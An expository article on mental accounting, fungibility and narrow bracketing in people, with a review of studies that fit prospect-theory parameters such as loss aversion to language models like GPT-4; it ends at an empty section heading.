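# Mental accounting in language models and in people, measured against utility theory

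## Mental accounts, interchangeable money and utility

Mental accounting is people's habit of sorting money by where it came from or what it is for, and treating a dollar in one category differently from a dollar in another. In *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, the economist Richard Thaler (1985) described two couples who went fishing and sent their salmon home by air. The airline lost the fish and paid them $300. They spent $225 of it on dinner, more than they had ever spent at a restaurant. Thaler wrote that they would not have bought the dinner if each couple's salary had instead gone up by $150 a year, although the raise would be worth more because it recurs every year. His explanation was that the couples had counted the $300 as both "windfall gain" and "food". Thaler was guessing, since the couples never received such a raise, but later experiments test the same pattern.

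A mental account is a category, such as entertainment or savings, that a person assigns money to and uses to tally gains and costs. Fungibility is the principle that any unit of money can replace any other, so its source or label should not affect a person's choices. The salmon dinner is an example of a choice that violates this principle. Researchers now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots, the same kind of question and compare their answers with people's and with the choices utility theory recommends.

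Thaler developed the idea by collecting examples of shoppers departing from textbook economics. In a 1980 paper, he argued that consumers often consider sunk costs (money already spent that cannot be recovered) and give too little weight to what else the same money could have bought. Meanwhile, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman were writing vignettes, short hypothetical scenarios that end in a question. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they asked 183 students to imagine arriving at a theatre and finding that they had lost a $10 bill. Of these students, 88% said they would still pay $10 for a ticket. Another 200 students imagined that they had lost a ticket they had already bought for $10, and only 46% said they would buy another. Both groups had lost $10 and faced the same ticket price. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people add the second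 ticket to the same mental account as the first, bringing the cost of the play to $20, while the lost bill is not linked specifically to the play.

In another of their vignettes, the shopper is buying a jacket and a calculator for a total of $140 and can save $5 on the calculator by driving 20 minutes to another branch. Of the respondents, 68% said they would make the trip when the calculator cost $15, and 29% when it cost $125. Tversky and Kahneman used the term "psychological account" for the frame that determines which outcomes a person evaluates together and which outcome counts as neutral. Thaler's 1985 paper combined these ideas into a model of the consumer, and his 1999 review, *Mental Accounting Matters*, summarized the work that followed.

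Mental accounting has several components, and an experiment can isolate each one. People combine some gains and losses and keep others separate, depending on which feels better. They judge the deal itself by comparing the price with one they think is normal or fair. They keep past costs in a mental account and carry them forward, as with the lost ticket. They label money by its source, so they spend a refund on things they would not buy with their salary. They also open and close accounts. While an account is open, they weigh earlier gains and losses together with whatever comes next. Closing it resets the reference point, the level from which they count gains and losses, according to *Representation Without Control* (2026).

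### Utility over total wealth

The standard theory of the consumer starts from a utility function U, which gives every bundle of goods a number, higher for bundles the person likes better. Write z for the bundle, p for the prices and I for income. The consumer looks for the z that makes U(z) as large as possible while Σ pᵢzᵢ ≤ I. Now suppose that income arrives in two labelled parts, a salary a and a refund b. The problem becomes

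max U(z) subject to Σ pᵢzᵢ ≤ a + b.

Only the sum a + b appears in it. Shift $300 from one label to the other and the consumer can afford exactly the same bundles, ranks them in the same order, and so has the same best choice. (A label that really restricts spending is another matter. A food voucher larger than the household's whole food bill does change what the household can buy.)

The standard for choices under risk is expected utility. The chooser weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest sum. For a person with total wealth W, a gamble that adds xᵢ with probability qᵢ has expected utility Σ qᵢ u(W + xᵢ). The formula doesn't treat past winnings separately because they are already part of W. Another of Thaler's anecdotes shows how ordinary behaviour can differ. Mr X is $50 up in a poker game and calls a $10 bet with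 a queen-high flush. Mr Y is even in the game, though his 100 IBM shares rose by half a dollar each that day, and he folds a king-high flush, the better hand. Both men are $50 richer, but Mr Y's gain is in a separate mental account from his poker money.

Expected utility theory puts few limits on preferences. A person can dislike risk intensely, which is represented by a utility function u that flattens as wealth grows, and still be consistent. A curved utility function is therefore not evidence of mental accounting by itself. A person violates the theory when their choice changes even though only the label on the money has changed.

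### The value function

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 as a description of how people choose, with no claim about how they ought to. Its value function measures how good or bad a gain or loss feels, counting from a reference point instead of from total wealth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it this form:

v(x) = x^α for x ≥ 0

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for x < 0

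Their median estimates were α = β = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. The exponent α determines how quickly the value of additional gains diminishes. At 0.88, doubling a gain multiplies its value by about 1.84, so the second $100 adds less than the first. β does the same for losses, so losing a second $100 hurts less than losing the first. λ represents loss aversion, the factor by which a loss weighs more than an equal gain. It equals that factor at every amount only because α and β are equal here. In general, the factor is λx^(β−α), which changes with the amount x, so λ alone can mislead when the fitted exponents differ.

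The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which exaggerate small chances and shrink moderate and large ones. The shape of v matters more for mental accounting. If v were one straight line, v(x) + v(y) would always equal v(x + y), so grouping two outcomes in one account or keeping them in two would make no difference. Because v is curved and has a kink at zero, the grouping can change the total.

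The 1992 estimates for people come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each received $25 for three one-hour sessions. Tversky and Kahneman called the estimation of such a complex model problematic and relied more on the qualitative pattern. When they asked what possible gain would make up for an even chance of losing $100, the median answer was $202, while the fitted curve, ignoring decision weights, gives about $251.

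Later studies have much more data but agree less. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and got a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. But Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, cite an analysis of 17 studies with a λ of 1.31, and a reanalysis of the Brown data by Yechiam and a co-author, where λ fell to 1.07 for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size and no ordering. Estimates also vary with the people sampled. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) ran three representative surveys of the US population, with 3,000 people and real incentives, and found about half of them loss tolerant, meaning willing to accept gambles that contain a loss and lose money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students and laboratory volunteers, had put the loss-averse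 share at 70–90%. A language model with a fitted λ just under 1 would be fairly ordinary among the 2024 survey respondents, though unusual among the 1992 students.

### Petrol and food benefits

Vignettes involve imaginary purchases, and people may be more careful with real money, so sales records are a better test. *Fungibility and Consumer Choice* (Hastings and Shapiro, 2013) begins with a household that has income M and must buy one unit of a good, either a cheap version at price P_L or an expensive one at P_H. If both prices rise by Δ, the household has M − P_L − Δ left for everything else after buying the cheap version, or M − P_H − Δ after buying the expensive one. The same amounts are left if its income falls by Δ and prices don't change. A household that treats money as fungible must therefore make the same choice in both situations.

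Petrol suits the test because it comes in three grades whose prices move roughly together. Hastings and Shapiro used records of 10.5 million purchases by 61,494 households from a US grocery chain with petrol stations, covering January 2006 to March 2009. A $1 rise in the price of petrol, which costs a typical household about $1,200 of income, made households 1.4 percentage points more likely to buy regular, the cheapest grade. A $1,000 loss of income was associated with an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points. In their model, the marginal utility of money rose 15 times more after a petrol price increase than after an equivalent loss of other income. Chicago Booth's *gas pump riddle* quotes the study as saying that ordinary income effects could account for the switching in 2008 only if the price spike had cut household incomes by almost $100,000.

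Two further results make this hard to explain away. In the second half of 2008, households switched to better grades of petrol as its price fell, even though the economy was collapsing. When petrol was expensive, shoppers did not switch to cheaper milk or orange juice, although poorer households do buy cheaper brands of both. The data were good enough to rule out an effect as large as the one for petrol.

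The cause is less certain. The model that fitted best assumed that households try to keep to their usual petrol spending, but models based on loss aversion and on attention to prices could reproduce the pattern almost perfectly once Hastings and Shapiro relaxed two of the assumptions. The stakes are also small, at a few cents a gallon.

Food benefits involve larger sums. The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives poor households a monthly electronic benefit that they can spend only on groceries. For most of these households, the restriction should have no effect. A household with cash income y and benefits b that spends f on eligible food has y − max(0, f − b) left for other things. If f is larger than b, this equals y + b − f, which is what the household would have left if the benefit were cash. Survey evidence suggests that 84% of recipient households spend at least the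 amount of their benefit on food at home.

Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, followed nearly half a million regular customers of a large grocery retailer from 2006 to 2012. They estimated the effect of benefits in three ways: from spending before and after a household joined the programme, from the timing of exits (which cluster at multiples of six months because of the recertification rules), and from changes that Congress made to benefit levels. The three estimates were similar, with each extra dollar of benefits raising spending on eligible food by 50 to 60 cents. They estimated the effect of cash from swings in petrol prices, which change how much money the same households have left to spend, and found that each extra dollar raised food spending by at most 10 cents. The gap remained among households that had already been spending more on food than the benefit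 was worth, for whom standard theory predicts that benefits and cash have the same effect. Recipients also used fewer coupons and bought fewer store brands after joining, but only for items that the benefit covers.

Earlier research on food stamps was more divided. One study of the programme's introduction estimated the effect on food spending at 16 to 32 cents per dollar of benefits, but its margins of error were too wide to distinguish this from the effect of cash. Two teams drew opposite conclusions about fungibility from the same pair of randomised trials, in which cash replaced the stamps. Hastings and Shapiro's estimates are far more precise, with a margin of error as small as 1.5 cents on the dollar. However, their data cover only one chain's regular customers, so a household that moved its food shopping to that chain on joining SNAP would look like one that had started buying more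 food. They checked this against national surveys and found only a weak relation between SNAP and the choice of shop. The evidence seems good enough to treat the violation of fungibility as real, though perhaps not to be sure of its exact size.

### Language models and stated choices

A language model is a program that takes in text, computes probabilities for what comes next and writes its reply piece by piece. In pretraining, developers adjust its internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well. In instruction tuning, they train it further on example requests with good answers, and usually also use human feedback, training the model towards replies that people rate highly.

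Language models might pick up mental accounting from their training text, which comes from people who treat refunds as fun money and includes the research papers on that behaviour. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether models copy human preferences of this kind, using two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, two models from 2024, that the currencies were worth the same but that people preferred, say, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of one or the other. Both models leaned towards fixed sums in the currency that people liked, though less so when that meant giving up half the expected payout. They did this even when the reported human choices were no evidence of a preference between the currencies, such as choosing 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which is simply the larger amount.

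That is close to a violation of fungibility on request. But the result concerns information in the prompt, and copying from a prompt may differ from what a model learns in training. The same caution applies to the study's finding that models given scientific papers on loss aversion became more loss averse when the papers reported a larger bias, even though the papers call it a bias. The prompt told the models to answer using only the text provided, so they were partly just following instructions.

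One could also expect the opposite, because training text includes economics textbooks that explain why sunk costs and labels should not matter, and a model can reproduce those explanations too. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models without special prompting lean more towards the normatively correct answer than people do.

Tuning could make a model more or less biased. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that three human biases, none of them mental accounting, were stronger in instruction-tuned models such as Flan-T5 and GPT-4. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and tuning. It tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and scored the results on 32 biases. Models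 with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data. Tuning still changed individual biases, and in different directions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the certainty effect (an extra preference for sure outcomes) went from 0.09 to 0.17 in the original T5 and from 0.00 to −0.13 in OLMo. Both models are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

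A model's answer to a vignette is a stated choice about what it would do with hypothetical money. People's answers are stated choices too, but researchers can offer people real money and see whether their choices change. Tversky and Kahneman did this in 1981 with a problem about two simultaneous gambles. When the money was hypothetical, 73% of respondents chose a combination strictly worse than another on offer. Tversky and Kahneman then cut the stakes to a fiftieth and told a new group of 126 people that one in ten of them would play for real money, and 60% still chose the worse combination. Researchers can't run this check in the same form on a model, because it has no income to lose.

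A model's stated choices can differ from its other statements. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) tested ten models and found little asymmetry between gains and losses in their choices, but a clear asymmetry in how they said each outcome felt when they rated it on its own. The asymmetry in the ratings may come from tuning that rewards agreeable, positive language, or from a positive slant in human writing generally.

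## When separate accounts lead to worse choices

The couples who spent their airline refund on dinner violated fungibility, but it is hard to say that this made them worse off. They may simply have enjoyed the dinner. To show that separate accounts are a mistake and not just an unusual taste, one needs a case where they cost a person money whatever that person's tastes are. Tversky and Kahneman supplied one in 1981 with their two simultaneous gambles. They asked 150 students to look at both of these decisions and then answer each one:

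- Decision 1: A, a sure gain of $240, or B, a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing.
- Decision 2: C, a sure loss of $750, or D, a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing.

In the first decision 84% chose A, and in the second 87% chose D. The strictly worse combination that 73% chose was A with D, while only 3% chose B with C. To see why A with D is worse, add up the results of the two decisions:

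| Pair | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A with D | $240 − $0 = +$240 | $240 − $1,000 = −$760 |
| B with C | $1,000 − $750 = +$250 | $0 − $750 = −$750 |

B with C is the same gamble as A with D, plus $10, so anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it, however they feel about risk. Economists say that B with C first-order stochastically dominates A with D, which means it gives at least as good a chance of ending up with any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the two rows as a single choice, all of them chose B with C.

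Each popular answer fits the value function when the two choices are evaluated separately. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, and ignoring decision weights, the sure $240 has a value of 240^0.88 ≈ 124 and the gamble on $1,000 has a value of 0.25 × 1,000^0.88 ≈ 109, so A is preferred. For the losses, C comes to about −339λ and D to about −327λ, so D is less bad. Loss aversion doesn't affect either choice, because λ multiplies both sides of the second comparison and is absent from the first. Both preferences come from the curvature of v, which makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. Choosing A gives up $10 of expected value, and choosing D doesn't recover it, because C and D have the same expected value.

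Making each decision on its own in this way is narrow bracketing. Broad bracketing means considering the decisions together and choosing the best combination. Ellis and Freeman (2020) point out in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* that narrow bracketing isn't quite the same as mental accounting. A mental accountant splits one budget into categories, while a narrow bracketer fails to combine decisions that arrived separately. The two coincide when each decision has its own account, as the gain and the loss seem to have here.

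*A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) considers whether a dislike of complicated gambles could explain the choice of A with D, but the two combinations are about equally complicated. Under some theories of disappointment, people can choose dominated gambles, but not one that equals another available gamble minus a fixed sum, as A with D does.

### Any change in risk attitude is enough

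*Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) proves that the problem shown by the 1981 pair extends well beyond people with an S-shaped value function. A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure amount a person likes exactly as much as the lottery, and its risk premium is its average payout minus its certainty equivalent. If adding the same sum to all of a lottery's prizes changes a person's risk premium at all, there is a pair of independent decisions in which that person will choose a dominated combination if they bracket narrowly.

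An example with ordinary risk aversion and no losses shows how. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of whatever the decision in front of them pays. A coin flip for $0 or $100 has a certainty equivalent of $25, so its risk premium is also $25. Now add $300 to both prizes. A coin flip for $300 or $400 has a certainty equivalent of about $348.20, and the premium has shrunk to $1.80. Offer the person these two decisions:

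- $26 for sure, or a coin flip for $0 or $100.
- $348 for sure, or a coin flip for $300 or $400.

They take the $26 in the first and the coin flip in the second, which leaves them with $326 or $426. The opposite choices would have left them with $348 or $448 at the same odds, so they are $22 worse off however the coin lands. In general, the loss is the gap between the two risk premiums, here $23.20, minus the small amounts by which they prefer each option they chose, here $1 and 20 cents.

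A trader can profit from that loss. Suppose the person starts with a ticket for the $0-or-$100 coin flip in one account and $348 in cash in another. The trader buys the ticket for $26, then offers to swap the $348 for $300 in cash and the same ticket. The person accepts, in effect buying the ticket back for $48. The person now has the same ticket but $22 less in cash, and the trader has gained that $22 without taking any risk.

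Rabin and Weizsäcker connect their result to an older theorem about "Dutch books", which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to whoever accepts them all. They estimated a typical utility function from the choices of a US survey sample, and calculated that a single pair of decisions, with amounts between −$1,550 and $2,500, could make a person with that function give up $183.40. They also proved that a person who mostly brackets broadly, and gives only a little weight to each decision on its own, can still end up with a dominated combination. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) extends the conflict with dominance to every non-trivial way of grouping decisions. These results do not show that traders exploit people this way. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they did not study whether such pairs arise naturally or whether anyone is willing and able to set them up.

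### When bracketing makes no difference

Some people are safe however they bracket. If utility is linear in money, a person cares only about the average payout, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

E[x + y] = E[x] + E[y].

The best x is then the same whatever y is. The other safe case is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), where the risk premium of a lottery stays the same however much one adds to all its prizes. A risk-averse person of this type has the utility function u(x) = −e^(−rx), with r > 0 measuring how much they dislike risk. If x and y are independent,

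E[u(x + y)] = E[e^(−ry)] × E[u(x)].

The first factor is positive and doesn't depend on x, so it can't change which x is best. The best choice for each decision is therefore the same whether it is made alone or in combination. The result for CARA utility requires the gambles to be independent, while the result for linear utility holds even if they are correlated.

Avoiding the dominated pair, A and D, in the 1981 problem is no evidence that a person or language model combined the two decisions. A subject that maximises expected value chooses B over A, because $250 is more than $240, and has no preference between C and D. It therefore avoids the dominated pair even if it considers each decision separately. A CARA subject also avoids it, because it chooses C if it dislikes risk and B if it likes risk. Broad and narrow bracketing would look identical in all these subjects.

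Ellis and Freeman add that the pair can't disprove narrow bracketing either, because every possible set of answers is compatible with it. Every set except A with D is also compatible with broad bracketing, so the test can distinguish the two only when someone chooses A and D.

### How often people bracket narrowly

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the 1981 pair of decisions in a London laboratory, using pounds and a hundredth of the original amounts, and in a US survey with the original dollar amounts. They told the laboratory participants a day in advance about the £22 they would receive for coming, so that a loss would feel more like losing their own money. Some groups saw the two decisions separately, and others saw the four possible combinations already added up.

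| Study and stakes | Presentation | People | Chose A with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, large, hypothetical | separate | 150 | 73% |
| Tversky and Kahneman, small, one in ten paid | separate | 126 | 60% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory, small, real | separate | 53 | 28% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory, small, hypothetical | separate | 44 | 34% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory, large, hypothetical | separate | 48 | 54% |
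| Rabin and Weizsäcker, survey, large, hypothetical | separate | 88 | 66% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory, small, real | combined | 45 | 0% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, survey, large, hypothetical | combined | 86 | 6% |

The share of people who choose A with D varies a lot, and 28% is far below the famous 73%. Real payment seems to matter less than the size of the stakes. The difference between 28% and 34% in the laboratory could easily be chance, while multiplying the hypothetical amounts by 100 raised the share to 54%. Presentation has a much clearer effect, since almost nobody chooses A with D after seeing the sums.

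In another of the survey's pairs, people chose between nothing and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600, and then between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. When this pair appeared without other tasks, 53% picked the dominated combination (nothing, then the gamble that could lose $1,000). After seeing the combinations added up, 38% still picked it. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation, so some dominated choices must have a cause other than narrow bracketing.

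An estimated 89% of people in the survey bracketed narrowly. This estimate relies on the strong assumptions that everyone has the same preferences and brackets either fully narrowly or fully broadly. Under the safer assumption that people prefer more money to less but may otherwise differ in any way, broad bracketing could account for at most 33% of the choices in the two groups where the comparison was possible. Education and mathematical skill made little difference, so difficulty with the arithmetic is probably not the main cause of narrow bracketing.

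Ellis and Freeman wanted a test that could rule out either narrow or broad bracketing for each person. In a simplified version of their shopping experiment, a shopper has $12 to spend in each of two shops and earns a dollar for every apple they can pair with an orange. Apples cost $1 and oranges $2 in the first shop, and the prices are reversed in the second. A narrow bracketer buys four of each fruit in both shops, making eight pairs. A broad bracketer buys 12 apples in the first shop and 12 oranges in the second, making 12 pairs. The experimenters set the payoffs, so they don't have to guess what the shopper wants.

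Three experiments tested this principle: one on investments with 99 people, one on gifts of money to two strangers with 102, and one on shopping with 101, according to the online appendix. In the gift experiment, when people had about $16 to divide in one part of a decision, the narrow bracketers gave $7.75 to one stranger and $8.25 to the other on average. The broad bracketers gave $14 and $2, then $0 and $12 in the other part, so that both strangers received $14. An observer who saw only the $14 and $2 gifts would have thought that the broad bracketers didn't care about fairness.

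Across the experiments, 40–43% of people made choices consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–15% with broad bracketing. In the investment and gift experiments, random choices would pass the full test for either pattern at most about once in 20,000 attempts, even with two errors allowed. The remaining people fitted neither pattern exactly. When Ellis and Freeman assigned each person to the best-fitting model, they classed 74% as narrow, 13% as broad and 6% as something in between. The 74% is lower than the survey's 89%, but it comes from a better test. In the shopping experiment, narrow bracketers earned $1.34 less than broad bracketers.

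In online follow-ups, a prompt to "examine both parts" got more people to look at both but had a limited effect on their choices. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen enough to bracket broadly but still didn't. Narrow bracketing could be expensive outside the laboratory. Zheng and Zhou (2025) note in *Too risky to hedge* that narrow bracketers ignore the risks they already face and so overlook investments that would offset them.

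### Reasons to keep separate accounts

This doesn't mean that a household should abolish its budget categories. Some of what looks like narrow bracketing may reflect a real preference. People who enjoy good financial news and dislike bad news when it arrives can rationally care about each small gain or loss separately. Rabin and Weizsäcker accept this for risks that play out over time, but it can't justify choosing A with D, because both gambles are settled at once and the person receives only one piece of news.

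Self-control is a better defence of separate accounts. Suppose someone has $100 for today and tomorrow and plans to spend it evenly, with logarithmic utility for each day. When today comes, they give tomorrow only 70% of the weight they give today. They choose today's spending c to maximise ln c + 0.7 ln(100 − c), and spend about $59. A $50 limit for today keeps them to their original plan, but it also stops them from spending more on a day when they have a good reason to. Ellis and Freeman cite a model by the economist Simone Galperti in which mental budgets are the best compromise between restraining this present bias and leaving room for changes in what a person needs.

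An agent without temptation doesn't benefit from the limit. With a weight of 1 on tomorrow, it spends $50 even without the limit, which can only hinder it when circumstances change. Language models learn from text by people who feel temptation, so whether a given model is free of it needs to be tested. When a model spends money for a user who has set aside $200 for food, keeping to that amount is a way of doing what the user wants, and the user may well have set the limit because of their own temptations.

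Separate accounts also save attention. With two options per decision, two decisions have four combinations, but n decisions have 2^n, so 20 have more than a million, too many for a shopper to check. Ellis and Freeman mention work by Botond Kőszegi and Filip Matějka that derives mental accounts from the cost of paying attention, and another model in which a person has different information at each decision. These are good reasons to bracket narrowly in daily life, but they do little to justify choosing A with D, since four additions are enough to compare the combinations and avoid it.

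A computer program can do far more additions than a person, so limited attention is a weaker defence for its use of separate accounts, though a million combinations can still be too many if each takes work to evaluate. Missing information may be the bigger problem. A model that handles two purchases in separate conversations with no shared memory can't combine them, however well it reasons. Its designers could give it a shared record. They could also have it treat small gambles as if utility were linear, so that it makes the same choices whether or not it combines them.

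The remaining defence is that categories make spending easy to monitor. Thaler compared household accounts with a company's books, which help people track and control spending. This applies to an artificial agent at least as much as to a person, because somebody has to check what it spent. But keeping separate records doesn't require making separate decisions. An agent could record the $1,000 gamble under one heading and the $750 loss under another, and still choose B with C because of their combined outcome. Only a fixed limit on each category forces the agent to make separate decisions, and the owner then has to judge whether the extra control justifies the worse choices.

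### Language models and paired decisions

No published experiment seems to give language models two simultaneous gambles of this kind and score the combination. *Can LLMs Mimic Human-Like Mental Accounting and Behavioral Biases?* (Leng, 2024) tests models on several parts of mental accounting, including whether they prefer to keep gains and losses apart, but that preference doesn't have to cost money.

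*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, which gave 12 models from around 2023 and 2024 classic questions from psychology, including a pair that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In the first question, a person has just received $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, the person has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for sure or equal chances of $1,000 and $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first question and gamble in the second, because they ignore the money they have just received.

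Bini and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus, a large model from 2024, gave the typical human answer to four of their six questions about preferences. So models of that period reproduced some human departures from expected utility. But each question in the 1979 pair involves only one decision, and a subject can get the pair wrong without choosing a dominated option. The pair tests whether the subject adds a fixed sum to a gamble, which is easier than finding the best combination of two choices.

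*Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* reports fitted loss-aversion values (λ) between 1.12 and 1.90 for four models, but these values don't predict how the models would answer the 1981 pair, because λ drops out of it.

A current model's answers to the 1981 pair would be hard to interpret, because the problem and its solution are on public web pages, including LessWrong's *AD/BC problem*, and the model may have learned the answer in training. Changing the amounts would reduce that risk, but a model could still pass by calculating expected values without combining the two choices. The shopping task avoids this difficulty because the experimenter states the payoff and a narrow bracketer buys different things from a broad one. Researchers could give a model both shops in one prompt, then each shop in a separate prompt with a note of what the other sells, and count the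 pairs of fruit it ends up with.

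## Fitting utility functions to language models

Most research on how language models handle risk uses single gambles, not pairs. Researchers typically take a formula such as the value function, ask a model many questions, and find the α, β and λ that best reproduce its answers. Economists have fitted the same formulas to people for decades, so a model's λ is easy to compare with a human one. These parameters are informative about risk and loss but much less so about mental accounting, because the questions never vary where the money came from.

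### From a game to a curve

Ross, Kim and Lo (*LLM economicus?*, 2024) tested nine models on three games from experimental economics. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 2.1, Mistral 7B and three sizes of LLaMA 2.

In the gambling game, for example, a standing instruction explains that the model will see a risky prospect and a list of sure amounts, and must accept or reject each sure amount. A second message contains one turn of the game, such as a prospect that loses $50 with 10% probability and $100 with 90% probability. The message gives the prospect's expected value, −$95, and lists seven sure losses: $50, $52.60, $56.41, $62.01, $70.23, $82.29 and $100. Someone who cares only about the average accepts the sure loss of $82.29 and rejects the sure loss of $100, so their certainty equivalent lies between those amounts. Tversky and Kahneman also showed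 people the expected value in 1992, so the comparison with people is fair on this point. Still, with −$95 printed in the prompt, a model can give risk-neutral answers just by comparing each sure loss with that number.

A model can reply differently to the same question each time because it draws each piece of text at random from the probabilities it has computed. Temperature controls how random the draw is, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely option. Ross and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and asked about each of 56 prospects 100 times, which makes 5,600 replies per model.

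The next step is a competence test. If a model rejects a sure loss of $62.01 but accepts one of $70.23, its answers have no single switching point and therefore no certainty equivalent. A model passed the gambling test if more than 80% of its replies were valid.

The last step is a regression. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, prospect theory gives a value of w(p) · x^α, where w(p) is the decision weight:

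w(p) = p^φ / (p^φ + (1 − p)^φ)^(1/φ)

With φ = 1, the weight equals the probability. People's usual distortion corresponds to a φ moderately below 1. A sure amount c has the value c^α, so the certainty equivalent is

c = x · w(p)^(1/α).

Two gambles on $100 show that a single answer can't separate α from φ. The table uses the 1992 medians for gains, α = 0.88 and φ = 0.61.

| Gamble | Average payout | Certainty equivalent, α only | Certainty equivalent, α and φ |
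|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $100 | $10 | about $7 | about $15 |
| 90% chance of $100 | $90 | about $89 | about $68 |

The curved value function lowers the certainty equivalent of both gambles, but the distorted weights raise it for the unlikely win and lower it for the likely one. With dozens of gambles, a regression can find the combination of curvature and weighting that fits best. Estimating loss aversion (λ) also requires gambles that mix gains and losses, because λ cancels out when every outcome is a loss.

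The two other games follow the same routine with different formulas.

| Game | Questions | What the fit estimates | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | offer part of a $2 to $10 pool, or respond to an offer | envy and guilt | 6 of 9 |
| Gambling | 56 prospects, with seven sure amounts each | risk aversion, loss aversion, decision weights | 2 of 9 |
| Waiting | 217 choices between money now and $1,000 later | how steeply value falls with delay | 3 of 9 |

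Of the nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed the gambling test. The fitted curves therefore describe the two most orderly models and do not show how language models behave in general.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

With gains, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were both closer to expected utility theory than people are. They did not distort probabilities, and they were less averse to risk. With losses, GPT-4 Turbo gambled to avoid a sure loss, as people do, and distorted probabilities even more than people do, while GPT-4 still avoided risk. The formula fitted GPT-4 (R² of 0.99) better than GPT-4 Turbo (0.92), which sometimes took bigger risks than its stated strategy implied.

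The evidence on loss aversion is less certain. Ross and colleagues describe it as weaker in language models than in people. But Ross (2024) found it stronger in *Examining LLMs in Economic Settings*, an MIT thesis from May of that year that also applied human experiments to language models. Different prompts or model versions could explain the disagreement. The formula may also contribute, because λ alone can be misleading when α and β differ. GPT-4's caution about losses implies a β above 1. A hypothetical subject with α = 1, β = 1.1 and λ = 1 would have no loss aversion judged by λ alone, yet would weigh a $100 loss 1.58 times as heavily as a $100 gain.

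In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a pool of money. If the other player rejects the offer, both get nothing. The standard formula for a player who receives x while the other receives y is

U = x − e · max(y − x, 0) − g · max(x − y, 0),

where e measures envy and g measures guilt. Suppose s is the smallest offer that a responder usually accepts from a pool of P. Treating the responder as indifferent at that point gives s − e(P − 2s) = 0, so e = s/(P − 2s). Someone who accepts $2 out of $10 but nothing less has an e of about 0.33, and someone who holds out for $4 has an e of 2. Most of the models accepted lower offers than people do, which is what a purely self-interested player would do. LLaMA 2 13B rejected everything.

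The guilt estimates are hard to trust. The appendix computes the guilt parameter g as one minus the average share the model offered. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 62% of the pool on average and GPT-4 offered 46%, so their guilt parameters are 0.38 and 0.54. The more generous model gets the lower guilt parameter, although in the formula more guilt makes a player offer more.

For the waiting game, Ross and colleagues fitted U = x/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k the rate at which waiting reduces value. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro all had a higher k than people, although the formula fitted Gemini poorly, with an R² of 0.57. Ross and colleagues call this irrational but grant that there is no agreed rational rate. Impatience by itself violates no axiom, but the formula's shape conflicts with standard theory because it implies that plans reverse as time passes. With k = 0.1 per month, $1,000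 in a month is worth $909 today, so $920 today is the better choice. If both payments are pushed back by a year, the $1,000 is worth $435 and the $920 is worth $418, so the $1,000 becomes the better choice. The waiting game always offers one payment immediately, so it can't show whether a model would reverse its choice in this way.

Ross and colleagues then tried to change GPT-4's behaviour in the gambling game, using 10 samples per question instead of 100. Instructions to be, or not to be, averse to risk or loss barely changed its curve for gains and shifted its curve for losses in an unexpected direction. Asking it to reason step by step made no substantial difference. One worked example shifted its answers as intended, but when the prompt included two examples, one with a gain and one with a loss, GPT-4 confused them and the effect weakened or disappeared.

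Playing a teenager or a senior citizen made GPT-4 less loss averse but left its risk aversion unchanged. When it gave advice instead, it suggested that senior citizens be less loss averse than teenagers or middle-aged people. So a curve fitted to a model's own choices may be a poor guide to the advice it gives customers.

All nine models date from 2023 or early 2024 and are now several generations old, so the findings are more dated than the procedure.

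### Loss aversion and selling in later models

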